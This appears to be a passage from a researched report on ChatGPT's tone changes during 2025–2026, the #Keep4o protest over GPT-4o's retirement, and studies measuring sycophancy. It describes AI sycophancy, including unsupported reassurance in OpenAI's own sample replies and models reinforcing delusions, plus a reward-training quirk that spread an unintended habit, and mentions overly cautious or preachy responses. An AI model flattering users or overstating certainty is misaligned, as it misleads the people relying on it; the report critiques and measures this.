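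| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Improved the tone of follow-ups and cut teasers such as "You'll never believe…" | Plainer |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Made answers tighter, with fewer follow-up questions and gratuitous emojis | Plainer |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Made it more natural, with fewer overlong or bulleted answers | More conversational |
| 24 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Made it adapt more when users clarify or push back | More accommodating |
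| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Shortened answers and added corrections where agreeing would not help | Plainer and franker |
| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 | Announced visual and interactive answers, with nothing on tone | Not stated |

OpenAI made the default warmer until January 2026, and most of its later changes made it plainer. The February update fits poorly with the company's account of GPT-4o's retirement. On 29 January, OpenAI said that improvements to the newer models' personality were "now in place". On 10 February it made GPT-5.2 Instant more measured, and on 13 February it moved GPT-4o's remaining users to GPT-5.2. The model they got was less warm than it had been on 29 January, though they could still select Friendly or turn the warmth up.

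Some of the later changes have little to do with warmth. In the January announcement, OpenAI also promised to address "overly cautious or preachy responses", and GPT-5.3 Instant was its first step. A string of caveats can seem cold or preachy to a user even when every caveat is true. The teasers that OpenAI cut two weeks after that release were chatty rather than cold, but they served to keep a conversation going whether or not the user needed it to.

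In June OpenAI wanted the model to adjust when users pushed back, instead of repeating its first approach. In August, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), it wanted "a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful". These aims are in tension, but they are compatible if the model can tell a user who has a point from one who is merely insistent. The August update also gave quick answers and slower, reasoned ones the same tone, so that asking for more thought would not feel like switching to a different model.

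### What a preset changes and what retraining changes

A style preset works mainly through instructions, and the model is the same one everyone else uses. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes part of the system prompt that OpenAI added whenever a user chose the Nerdy style.

Suppose a customer tells ChatGPT she wants to leave her job and open a candle shop. If she has selected the Friendly setting, the model might receive an instruction such as "be warm and chatty" (an invented wording) before her message. That can lead it to add a sentence about how exciting the plan sounds. The instruction doesn't teach the model anything about retail, and it can't make the model write as GPT-4o would have, because GPT-4o's habits came from its own training.

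Retraining changes the model's weights, so the new tone appears without any instruction, even for people who never open their settings. It takes longer than editing a prompt and is harder to undo, and a company can't retrain its model separately for every customer.

| | Preset or warmth control | Retrained default |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets it | The user who chooses it | Everyone using that model |
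| How quickly it takes effect | At once, including in existing chats since November 2025 | When the company releases the new version |
| How to undo it | The user changes the setting | The company restores the old version or trains again |
| Main weakness | The model may follow the instruction unevenly | One manner for people who want different ones |

OpenAI has acknowledged that instructions can be an unreliable way to shape a model's behaviour. In July 2025 it released study mode, in which ChatGPT asks students questions instead of simply answering theirs. OpenAI said the feature ran on custom system instructions, which could cause inconsistent behaviour and mistakes across conversations. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked. A tone setting has the same problem, because it depends on how reliably the model follows instructions.

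In one of OpenAI's samples for GPT-5.1, a user tells the chatbot always to reply in six words, then asks where to travel in the summer. GPT-5 gives a six-word answer and then adds two more paragraphs, while GPT-5.1 Instant stops at six words in both replies. If a model breaks such a simple rule within one reply, a user can't count on it to follow a subtler one, such as "be encouraging, but tell me when I'm wrong", for a whole evening.

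The two methods overlap more than the table suggests, because OpenAI also trains its models to perform the presets well. As a side effect, starting with GPT-5.1 in 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces this to training for the Nerdy personality, in which the company had unknowingly given especially high rewards to such metaphors.

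Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 came out, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The Nerdy style produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so a Nerdy answer had, on average, nearly 80 times as many as an answer in any other style. The other third appeared in answers to people who had not chosen Nerdy. The habit spread through a feedback loop in which some of the model's own answers, including ones with goblins, became training examples. After that, the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy instructions.

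A stray goblin in an answer is harmless, but praise could spread the same way. If OpenAI rewarded a model for being encouraging in Friendly mode, it might also become more encouraging for people who had chosen Efficient. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the goblin case shows that a company can accidentally change everyone's default while tuning an option that few people use.

OpenAI can withdraw a preset, just as it can withdraw a model. It removed Nerdy on 17 March 2026 and moved the people who had chosen it to the default. In its notice, OpenAI did not mention goblins and said the change was meant to simplify the options and improve responses.

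### The limits on what a user may switch on

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Since September 2025 the order, from highest to lowest, has been Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. Root rules apply in every conversation and nobody can override them. Instructions from any higher level can override Guidelines.

In October 2025, two weeks before GPT-5.1, OpenAI added a Root-level section called "Respect real-world ties". It discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, even if they regard it as a companion. Under the same revision, when a user shows signs of delusion or mania, the model should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing the belief. If a man thinks his neighbours are signalling to him through the street lights, ChatGPT may tell him that his situation sounds frightening, but it should not agree with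 him about the lights, even if he has set it to Friendly.

OpenAI sets stricter limits for teenagers. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, and in August 2026 it clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for them. It trained GPT-5.6 Sol to avoid romantic role-play with users who seem to be under 18 and to avoid presenting itself as a substitute for their real relationships. Since January 2026 ChatGPT has estimated users' ages from account details and patterns of use, and adults it wrongly treats as teenagers can verify their age with a selfie.

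The safety router also remains. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro users from the fast model to a reasoning model, but it kept the right to switch them for safety purposes, and no tone setting prevents those switches.

These rules describe what OpenAI intends, but its models have sometimes fallen far short of them, as the first GPT-5 did in the company's own tests of emotional reliance.

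### Whether "Good question" is already flattery

One objection is that OpenAI's small touches are themselves mildly sycophantic. Tangermann's headline described the warmer GPT-5 as more sycophantic. OpenAI had already said, when it announced the August update, that this kind of warmth differs from sycophancy and that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy compared with GPT-5's previous personality.

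That reply relies on a narrow definition of sycophancy. In August OpenAI defined it as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere", but its account of the April 2025 failure had used the word more broadly, for answers that may contain no flattery. OpenAI also compared the model with the previous week's GPT-5, which users had just called cold, so even if sycophancy did not rise, that shows only that the company had not made a reserved model worse.

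The three kinds of acknowledgement that OpenAI listed carry different risks. Recognising that someone is having a hard week involves no judgement of their ideas. "Good question" does, but most people hear it as a courtesy, and it matters little whether it is true. "Great start" is a verdict on the user's work. If the candle-shop customer pastes in her business plan and the answer opens with "Great start", the model has misjudged a plan that loses money every month, even if it mentions the rent two paragraphs later.

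Another of OpenAI's own samples for GPT-5.1 shows how easily a warmer tone can change the content of an answer. A user who spilled coffee before a meeting asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 answers that most people "probably" didn't, and explains that we tend to overestimate how much others notice our mishaps. GPT-5.1 Thinking answers, "no, they didn't," adds that colleagues probably respected the user for powering through, and calls this resilience.

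Neither model had information about what the colleagues thought. The earlier answer acknowledged that uncertainty, but the warmer one left it out. Li and colleagues proposed a test that counts overstated certainty and groundless praise in response to a user's hopes as signs of sycophancy. The stakes are tiny, and GPT-5's answer was also kind, since it too told the user they were competent. But OpenAI chose this exchange to advertise a better tone, and part of what it presented as an improvement was unsupported reassurance.

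Defenders of the settings can say that, since December 2025, anyone who dislikes the praise has been able to turn it down. This helps people who notice flattery and find it irritating. Someone who believes the flattery has no reason to change the setting, and someone who depends on it might turn it up. The fixed limits protect these users from the worst outcomes, such as a chatbot that feeds a delusion, but they are not designed to stop a chatbot from overpraising a business plan.

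### Users who preferred the colder GPT-5

The August update also drew complaints. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quoted two replies to OpenAI's post on X. Mark Valorian wanted a chatbot that would "dispense information parsimoniously" and not pretend to be human, and he asked OpenAI not to make a silent majority suffer for the sake of a vocal minority. A user called Gosucoder wrote that the change made GPT-5 better suited to people who form attachments to AI than to people who use it as a tool.

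In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a participant whose team was about to release software built on GPT-5 worried that the model was changing yet again. "Great question!" had begun to appear in answers that had not contained it before. Another participant asked whether the software used the API model that follows ChatGPT, which would have explained the change, and was told that it used ordinary GPT-5. A developer who gave the model a plain professional instruction had seen no change. It is unclear from the thread whether OpenAI had altered the API model or people were noticing a phrase it had always used occasionally.

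One passage in the thread resembles a #Keep4o post. The writer had grown "quite attached" to the GPT-5 of the past week and called its clinical manner transformative for the team's work. The attachment was practical and did not involve companionship, but it had formed within days, and to a model that others were calling cold. People object when a chatbot they rely on changes its manner, whether it becomes warmer or colder.

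Letting users set the tone works well for people who want a plain chatbot. In August 2025 they could select Robot, which OpenAI described as precise and emotionless, and they could later select Efficient or lower the warmth. Developers could build on a dated snapshot of the model.

Letting users set the tone solves less than it appears to, because most people probably never change a default. Nerdy's 2.5% share of responses gives a rough idea of how popular an option can be. If each of the seven alternatives that OpenAI offered from November had been as popular, they would together have produced 17.5% of responses, leaving 82.5% to the default. OpenAI can therefore offer eight tones and still decide how ChatGPT speaks to most of its billion weekly users.

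A company's choice of default tone therefore matters more than the number of tones it offers, and companies choose differently. A reporter for Tom's Guide thought that Anthropic's Claude was more straightforward than ChatGPT and had fewer personality traits, while OpenAI preferred its chatbot to be friendly. This was one journalist's impression in August 2025, when ChatGPT was changing the most.

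Neither group of complainants could show that it spoke for most users, since people choose whether to reply to a company's post on X or sign a petition. OpenAI had better evidence from its A/B tests, but in its August note it cited only "user feedback" and gave no figures.

### Why a Friendly setting did not replace GPT-4o

The most committed protesters did not accept a tone setting as a substitute for GPT-4o. The Friendly setting and the warmth control were both available when OpenAI announced the model's retirement, but protesters still petitioned, held a vigil and asked for its weights.

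An instruction to be warm changes how a model phrases things. But someone who has talked to the same character for a year also knows its jokes and its way of noticing a bad mood, which came from GPT-4o's weights and a long shared history. The subscriber who said that her companion was "not Rui" without GPT-4o was complaining about the loss of that particular character, not about a lack of friendliness.

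A preset also keeps the same name when the model changes. A subscriber who chose Friendly when GPT-4o disappeared in February 2026, and who accepted each new everyday model as OpenAI introduced it, would have used the setting with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 in less than eight months. Even if the instructions behind Friendly never changed, each model would have followed them differently, so the setting did not provide the continuity that some users wanted.

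OpenAI can answer that it never offered a replacement for a particular character. It said that it wanted to give people more control over how ChatGPT feels to use, and that nearly everyone had already moved to newer models. On that view, the settings were for the many users who liked a friendly tone, and no update could satisfy the few who wanted GPT-4o itself.

It is unclear how many people belong in each group, but OpenAI could easily have tested this. It could have shown GPT-4o's users pairs of unlabelled answers to their own questions, one from GPT-4o and one from a newer model set to Friendly. Those who liked the newer answers as much would have been missing a tone, while those who reliably picked out GPT-4o would have been missing something that a setting can't restore.

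Altman has suggested memory as another way to provide continuity. In August 2025 he said that OpenAI's next model would adapt to each user and that memory was the key to making ChatGPT personal, according to Asianet Newsable. If ChatGPT keeps a record of someone's routines, preferences and past conversations, some of the relationship might survive a change of model. In November 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT offer to update a user's style preferences when they asked for a certain tone, and in June 2026 ChatGPT began to update its memories of users automatically.

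Adaptation weakens one of the best features of the middle position, which is that users make the choice and can see it. Someone who moves a warmth control knows what they asked for, but they may not notice a change when a chatbot gradually learns that they respond well to encouragement. OpenAI lets users inspect and edit a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and since May 2026 it has shown which memories and past chats helped shape an answer, though it warns that this view may not include every factor.

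## Who protested, and what they said they had lost

The right remedy depends on what the protesters had lost. A Friendly setting might satisfy people who missed GPT-4o's tone, but it offers little to those who lost a companion. People who had built their work around the model mainly needed time to adapt, and people angry at being overruled wanted the old model menu back. Most of the evidence comes from #Keep4o posts by people who had already taken a side. OpenAI's figure for how many people still used the model is the only measure that includes those who didn't speak up.

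### Attachment and work in the first nine days

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts, including replies, that carried the hashtag on X from 6 to 14 August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o and then restored it. The posts came from 381 accounts. More than half of the accounts posted only once, but one posted 79 times and the ten busiest wrote 28% of the posts, so her percentages describe the posts rather than the people who wrote them.

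Two coders read every post and marked it with any of ten codes, each for a particular way of depending on the model. Lai groups the codes into relational attachment, where people treat the model as a companion and feel its loss as a personal one, and instrumental dependency, where they rely on it because they have built work or routines around it. She counted 402 relational posts (27%) and 192 instrumental ones (13%), including 93 (6%) that were both. The other figures in this table are calculated from these by subtraction.

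| What the post expressed | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Relational attachment only | 309 | 21% |
| Instrumental dependency only | 99 | 7% |
| Both | 93 | 6% |
| Some other coded dependency | 110 | 7% |
| None of the ten codes | 871 | 59% |

Relational posts were about twice as common as instrumental ones. One user wrote to a companion called Hugh, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." Another compared using a new model to meeting a new person. In an instrumental post, someone who ran a creative business called the model's sudden removal a "huge blow". Some complaints didn't fit neatly into either group. One user didn't care that GPT-5 might be smarter, because "a lot of smart people are assholes".

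Most posts had no code, but the people who wrote them may still have lost something. The codes record ways of depending on a model, so a post that said only "bring it back" or linked to a petition would probably get none. The 27% is the share of posts that expressed an attachment, and the share of authors who felt one could be higher or lower.

The boundary between the groups is also less clear than the totals suggest. Lai's codebook lists "reverse tool perception", speaking of the model as more than a tool, among the relational codes. But the coders gave that label to 489 posts, more than the whole relational total, so the total probably leaves it out. If the 110 posts in the fourth row are counted as relational, the relational share rises to about 35%.

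Few of the 192 posts counted as instrumental seem to be about work. Only 55 posts (3.7%) had the code for productivity, and one had the code for relying on the model to make decisions. At least 136 of the instrumental posts must therefore have qualified in another way, most likely through a code called "personal relevance". The codebook defines this as feeling valued, validated and understood, which is closer to what campaigners call warmth, and critics call flattery, than to a lost workflow. One coder applied it to 143 posts and the other to about 64, and Lai's published agreement figures imply that they agreed on only about 40.

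Explicit complaints about lost work may have made up about 4% of these posts. That figure is a poor guide to how many people lost work, because a developer with a broken product had little reason to post under a hashtag about saving GPT-4o.

### Anger at the loss of choice

Lai measured loss of choice separately from the ten codes. The two coders graded each post from 0 to 3 on how strongly it described such a loss. Lai then wrote word lists so that software could do the same grading, and checked its grades against the coders'. Her accuracy figures imply that the coders saw some loss of choice in about 665 posts, or 45%, while the software flagged only 83.

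In the human reading of the posts, more objected to how OpenAI made the change than expressed attachment to the model. The 45% category is broad because its mildest grade includes complaints that the change came suddenly or without warning. Many of these posts may also have expressed grief. Still, when OpenAI later explained why it had restored GPT-4o, it didn't mention users' anger at having no say.

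Lai's finding that posts about lost choice were more likely to claim a right rests on the software's grades. She expresses it as a risk ratio, which compares how common something is in two groups:

risk ratio = share of lost-choice posts that claim a right ÷ share of other posts that claim a right

Among posts that the software flagged for lost choice, 27.7% claimed a right, compared with 14.9% of the others. Rights claims were 1.85 times as common in the flagged posts, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of ratios that fit the data) of 1.28 to 2.68.

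The percentages let one work back to the numbers of posts, which show where the difference comes from.

| How the post described the change | Posts | Posts claiming a right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wording about lost choice | 1,399 | 209 | 14.9% |
| Mild, such as "suddenly changed" | 11 | 1 | 9.1% |
| Explicit, such as "can't choose" | 41 | 6 | 14.6% |
| Coercive, such as "forced" | 31 | 16 | 51.6% |

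Of the 52 mild and explicit posts, 7 (13%) claimed a right, a slightly lower share than among posts that never mentioned choice. The whole difference comes from the 31 posts with the strongest wording, of which 51.6% claimed a right. If four of those posts had left out the claim, the share would have been 39%. Even if all 31 came from different people chosen at random, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from about 35% to 68%. Some may have come from the same person, given how much the ten busiest accounts wrote.

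The word lists also appear to overlap. Lai's examples of coercive wording include "removed without consent", and her examples of rights language include "consent", so a post with that phrase could have counted as both because of one word. Another error may work the other way. The software missed most of the posts that human coders had graded as describing a loss of choice. Those posts are in the comparison group, where they may make the two groups look more alike than they were.

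Lai calls the jump among the 31 posts suggestive and describes all her results as associations, but she also concludes that the loss of choice was a "key catalyst" for the protest. The human grades support the more modest claim that complaints about lost choice were very common. There is only weak evidence that losing that choice turned users' private grief into a campaign for rights.

### Eight months of posts

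Wu studied a much larger collection of 61,846 original #keep4o posts on X, written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu left out replies, reposts and quotes. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, and the average account wrote nearly ten posts, so the collection gives more weight than Lai's to people who stayed with the campaign.

Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family as GPT-4o, to classify the posts. The model set aside 4,427 as too fragmentary to interpret. Of the remaining 57,419, about 40% gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to its removal. GPT-4o mini could assign up to two reasons to each post, so the shares for each reason total more than 100%.

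| Reason | Posts | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and relational continuity | 8,403 | 37% |
| Interaction style and response quality | 7,002 | 31% |
| User rights and legitimacy | 6,691 | 29% |
| Lack of equivalent alternatives | 6,448 | 28% |
| Public value and social ethics | 5,763 | 25% |
| Personalised support and collaborative history | 2,597 | 11% |
| Other explicit reasons | 365 | 2% |

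The most common reason was the relationship with the model, but well under half of these posts mentioned it. Personalised support, meaning help with work, study, creative projects and daily life, was the smallest of the main categories. This category is the closest to a complaint about a lost workflow, yet 63% of its posts also mentioned trust or the relationship.

BBC News' *She didn't expect to fall in love with a chatbot* (2026) illustrates that overlap through a Michigan woman, called Rae in the report, who sells handmade jewellery. After a difficult divorce, she asked ChatGPT for advice on diet, supplements and skincare, and over time she fell in love with the chatbot character, whom she named Barry. A researcher would have classed her use in the first weeks as practical, but by the time OpenAI announced the model's retirement, she was losing a partner.

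About a third of the posts that cited users' rights gave no other reason, the highest proportion among the main categories. Only 11% of posts about interaction style gave no other reason, and 42% also cited trust or the relationship. A Friendly setting might please people who only missed GPT-4o's style, but in Wu's data most people who praised that style also gave other reasons for favouring the model.

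Wu also recorded what the posts demanded. Of the 27,560 that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, 42% asked it to restore or maintain access to GPT-4o, 21% objected to routing and other changes in the model's behaviour, and 1% asked for compensation. More than half of these posts therefore did not ask for the old model.

These numbers are provisional. Wu has so far checked the labels for reasons, but not those for themes or demands. One human reader and five language models independently coded 200 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the human reader's agreement with the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 for personalised support to 0.80 for the lack of alternatives among the six main reasons, and was 0.50 for the small "other" category. The categories in the middle of the table are close enough that better coding could change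 their order.

The collection also seems to be connected to the campaign. In its May 2026 case file, about three months before Wu's preprint, #Keep4o Community cited an analysis of the same number of posts, 61,846, over the same eight months, also sorted into themes, reasons and demands. Two separate collections would be unlikely to match so exactly. Wu signs as an independent researcher, and the campaign may simply have used results that Wu had shared or published earlier. Such a link doesn't make the counts wrong, but it makes the missing checks more important.

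The two versions also show how much the results depend on coding rules. The case file lists 4,951 posts that cite a trusted relationship, and Wu's preprint lists 8,403 in the nearest category. In both, that is a little over a third of the posts that gave a reason. The share saying no other model was good enough was 18% in the case file and 28% in the preprint. The campaign claims the movement produced more than a million posts. That figure may include the replies and reposts that Wu excluded, but the case file does not explain how it was calculated.

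### Why so few posts mentioned alternatives

Only 1,331 of the posts that Wu classified, or 2.3%, were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another company's chatbot or reaching GPT-4o through the API. Wu takes this to mean that people were disputing whether a replacement could work at all, rather than asking how to switch. That fits the 28% of reasoned posts that said no equivalent existed.

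Posts under #Keep4o are poor evidence of how many people left. Wu's method gave each post one main theme, so a post that mentioned Claude in passing would count under something else. More importantly, people who had moved to another chatbot had little reason to keep posting under the hashtag. In the terms Lai borrows from Hirschman, the hashtag mostly captures voice (protesting) rather than exit (leaving).

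The campaign's own survey, *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025), supports this. It found that 55% of the people still using GPT-4o had spent time or money looking for alternatives. Among GPT-4o users who had left ChatGPT, 97% named the automatic switching to other models as a reason, and 80% called it the main one. These users had partly lost GPT-4o while ChatGPT still offered it.

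### Japanese and English posts

Naito found that Japanese and English posts differed in more than attachment. He put each of his 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from the first two days into a single category.

| Main content | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional attachment | 58 | 29 |
| Criticism of the company or its governance | 1 | 6 |
| Usage habits or effects on daily life | 3 | 5 |
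| Insults or attacks | 1 | 7 |
| Comparison of performance | 1 | 5 |
| Other, including jokes and memes | 10 | 24 |

Expressions of attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones, a twofold difference. Naito summarises the contrast with an odds ratio of 5.9, which sounds more dramatic. This ratio divides the Japanese odds, about 3.6 posts with such an expression for every one without, by the English odds of about 0.6.

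Naito offers a cultural explanation. Psychologists have argued that people in East Asia tend to see themselves through their relationships, while Westerners tend to see themselves as separate individuals. On this view, Japanese users were more likely to describe the change as a broken bond. But Naito did not measure how the posters saw themselves. Differences in who uses X in the two countries, or in how they write there, could produce the same pattern.

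Naito's coding rules may also have widened the gap. He put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, and he reports that emotional tone was ambiguous more often in the Japanese posts. The second coder was GPT-5, the model many of the posts complained about. Its coding differed from his on 27 posts, and he settled those cases himself.

Giving each post only one category also hides the mixture that Lai and Wu found. The Japanese user who had cried all morning also asked OpenAI to let people choose the earlier model again. Naito counted the post as attachment, though it was also a complaint about choice. The contrast is still large enough that Lai's English-only sample probably understates how much of the worldwide protest was about attachment.

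These three studies suggest that the loss people most often described in personal terms was an attachment to the model, and that anger at OpenAI's conduct was at least as widespread. Lost work came a distant third in posts under the hashtag, where complaints about it would be least expected. The three kinds of loss call for different remedies, which helps explain why restoring GPT-4o in August quietened the dispute only for a while. Paying users had the model back, but OpenAI could still reroute their conversations and decide alone when to withdraw it.

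### Whom the surveys reached

Duchesne and Xu recruited respondents in December 2025 through the #keep4o hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. They advertised the questionnaire as a survey of GPT-4o's impacts or its accessibility impacts, and told people that the answers would support advocacy and legal analysis. Both say they belong to the campaign and use GPT-4o as an aid. They excluded people who failed questions checking their attention and their use of the models, and the campaign's case file reports the answers of the remaining 645.

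An advertisement like that attracts people who have a particular kind of experience to describe. About 65% of the GPT-4o users who answered reported a disability, illness or mental health condition. Their answers help show what such users valued but are nearly useless for estimating how many of ChatGPT's users are like them.

The answers about routing are more informative, because only users could report these events. Of 421 people still using GPT-4o, 92% said ChatGPT had switched models when they shared personal experiences or feelings, and 71% said it had happened during creative writing. Nearly half said they had lost support at a critical moment. Since most users can't see why a switch occurs, some may have blamed routing for a change that had another cause.

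Respondents also rated how well they were functioning before they used GPT-4o, during what Duchesne and Xu call stable access, and after 7 August 2025. On a ten-point scale, people without a health condition reported a gain of 3.0 points during stable access and a loss of 3.8 afterwards. This left them worse off, by their own ratings, than before they had ever used the model, even though they still had it when they answered. Losing a reliable source of support could explain the drop, but so could anger at OpenAI, which would affect how people remembered the earlier period and judged the later one.

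Unlike the posts, the campaign's collection of testimonies emphasizes practical success, which is rare among the reasons in Wu's table. The 4o Resonance Library's *How many people has GPT-4o transformed?*, which had gathered 722 accounts by then, highlights finished manuscripts and growing businesses and presents them as achieved without dependency. The library's stated goals include demonstrating measurable benefits and advocating for accessible AI. Practical results persuade outsiders more than grief does, so what people say they lost probably depends partly on whom they are trying to convince.

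Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* gives some sense of how many people befriend chatbots, although its survey was not about GPT-4o. In it, 27% of American adults who use the internet reported significant emotional or social interactions with AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. A third of that group, or about 9% of online adults, considered their chatbot a friend. That is many millions of people, far more than ever posted under the hashtag, so most of them evidently did not protest publicly. Some were using other companies' chatbots, and others may have still felt the same friendship after an update.

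### How many people 0.1% represents

OpenAI gave its figure of 0.1% without a number of people. The press estimate of 800,000 comes from multiplying it by 800 million.

The trouble is that 800 million was ChatGPT's number of weekly users, meaning everyone who had used it at least once in seven days. OpenAI's percentage describes a single day. Many people open ChatGPT only once or twice a week, so a day's users are fewer than a week's. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of the people using ChatGPT on a given day, the calculation should be:

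people choosing GPT-4o that day = 0.1% × people using ChatGPT that day

OpenAI's wording could mean that 0.1% of its daily users or 0.1% of its whole user base chose the model on a typical day. The first reading, with an invented figure of 400 million daily users, gives 400,000 people, half the press estimate. On the second reading, the press estimate of 800,000 would be right.

The number of people who relied on GPT-4o could still have been higher than either figure, because not all of them would have used it daily. If 400,000 people chose it each day, the weekly total would be 400,000 with the same people every day, but 1.4 million (400,000 × 7 ÷ 2) with each person using it on only two days a week. The press estimate may therefore be too high as a daily count and too low as a weekly one.

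OpenAI's 0.1% figure is a share of a total that included free users, who could not select GPT-4o. The share among users who could select it is 0.1% divided by the proportion of users who paid. OpenAI's announcement didn't give that proportion, so the table uses several possible values.

| If paying users made up this share of the day's users | GPT-4o's share of paying users that day |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 4% |
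| 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 0.5% |

The relevant figure is the share of daily users who pay for ChatGPT. Paying users probably use it more often, so they would make up a larger share of daily users than of weekly ones. If they were 5% of weekly users but 10% of daily users, GPT-4o's share among paying users would be 1%, not 2%.

On any of these assumptions, GPT-4o's users were a small minority of subscribers by January, but their share was 5 to 40 times what a casual reader would infer from OpenAI's figure. They may have mattered more to OpenAI's revenue than to its traffic. Whether that made the model worth keeping depends on its running costs, which OpenAI didn't disclose.

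The figure also leaves out people who had already given up GPT-4o, because OpenAI measured who was still choosing it after almost six months. In August 2025 GPT-4o was the default, and hundreds of millions of people lost it at once, most of them without complaint. By January some of those who had cared about it had left ChatGPT. Others had got used to GPT-5, or had given up on GPT-4o because they might be switched to another model mid-conversation.

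Even so, far more people used the model each day than went on record with their views. Wu found 6,270 accounts posting over eight months, and the main petition had 23,930 signatures by October 2026. Those figures would equal about 1.6% and 6% of the 400,000 daily users, but some posters and signatories no longer used the model or never had. Wu also counted 58 million views of the posts, but one person can account for many views, and people who see a post don't necessarily agree with it.

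The other people who still chose GPT-4o each day did so for unknown reasons. They may have been quietly attached to it, used to its prose, or unwilling to change a setting that worked. OpenAI could have surveyed a random sample of them before it announced the retirement, and it would have learned more about users' grief, work and desire for choice than it could from posts under a hashtag.

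## Whether warmth can be had without sycophancy

Posts and surveys show that people missed GPT-4o's manner, but not whether they missed a kind tone or flattery, because someone who feels understood has little reason to ask why. Researchers can get closer to an answer by giving GPT-4o and GPT-5 similar conversations and scoring the replies. The answer affects what OpenAI could offer its unhappy users. When the company made GPT-5 friendlier in August 2025, it said that sycophancy had not risen. Experiments since then have produced conflicting results on how easily a company can make a model warmer without making it more flattering.

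### How much less GPT-5 flattered

OpenAI tried to make GPT-5 less sycophantic. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, the company collected conversations that resembled real ones, scored the answers for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI says this kind of post-training affects a model's answers more than editing the system prompt, which was part of how it had tried to fix GPT-4o that spring.

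OpenAI then compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o offline, using a fixed set of messages that could provoke a bad answer. GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. The fast GPT-5 model that replaced it scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning model scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also checked a random sample of answers to real users. Sycophancy was less common with the fast GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

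These are large falls, but OpenAI did not say how common sycophancy had been before. If, hypothetically, GPT-4o flattered users in ten of every 100 answers, a 75% fall would leave two or three. If it did so in one of every 100, most users would hardly notice the change. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 to do well on its own sycophancy score, and a model can learn to do that without fully losing the habit. The company did not say how similar that score was to the ones it used for testing.

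Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations to AI developers, paid 490 people to hold 850 conversations on subjects such as sensitive life advice and venting. Each person wrote a message and saw two unlabelled replies, one from the API version of ChatGPT's GPT-4o and one from its GPT-5 equivalent. They marked GPT-4o as having some problem with sycophancy in 9% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2%, a fall of about 78%, which is close to OpenAI's figures. However, Surge AI chose only subjects where personality matters.

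In one of Surge AI's examples, a user complained of having no success in dating. GPT-4o's reply briefly suggested looking for a pattern, but was mostly reassurance that the user was "worthy of love, just as you are". GPT-5's reply suggested asking trusted friends for feedback and working on self-awareness. Nothing in GPT-4o's reply was false, but it gave someone with a recurring problem little reason to change.

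*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in longer conversations. The researchers held 56 conversations of 20 turns each, some in ChatGPT and some through the API, and two research assistants and GPT-5 graded each one. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, escalated less and reinforced delusions less. The sample is small, about 14 conversations per model in each setting if they were split evenly, and GPT-5 was both a grader and a model under test. But the audit included the product people actually used, and the results there differed a great deal from those through the API. Surge AI's comparison used only the API.

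Sam Paech, who also worked on the audit, created Spiral-Bench, another outside test that simulates 30 conversations with an impressionable user. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 scored over 86 points, among the highest results, while a version of DeepSeek's R1 model scored 22.4. That shows GPT-5 was hard to draw into a delusion, but it doesn't show how much the model had changed from GPT-4o.

### Whether GPT-5 was also less warm

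Surge AI's evaluators slightly preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5, by 48% to 43%, with the rest undecided. Surge AI calls this a clear preference, but if each conversation counts as an independent vote, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The evaluators thought GPT-4o had more emotional intelligence and sounded less robotic, though they called both models robotic in more than half of their responses. GPT-5 often gave a bulleted list of solutions to someone who wanted to vent, and GPT-4o made the same mistake less badly.

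None of those complaints is about flattery. A person can listen to someone's bad day without praising them, so at least part of what GPT-5 lacked was ordinary warmth. The evaluators may still have undercounted GPT-4o's flattery, because they probably reported it mostly when it annoyed them. One praised GPT-4o for sensing the vulnerability in a message and replying like a friend, but another reader might have found the same reply indulgent.

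Keeman and Keeman tested models on emotionally difficult conversations, measuring both empathy and safety, and found no loss of empathy. On their ten-point empathy scale, GPT-4o averaged 8.73, o4-mini 8.80 and GPT-5-mini 8.83, differences small enough to be due to chance. They conclude that users were wrong about what had changed.

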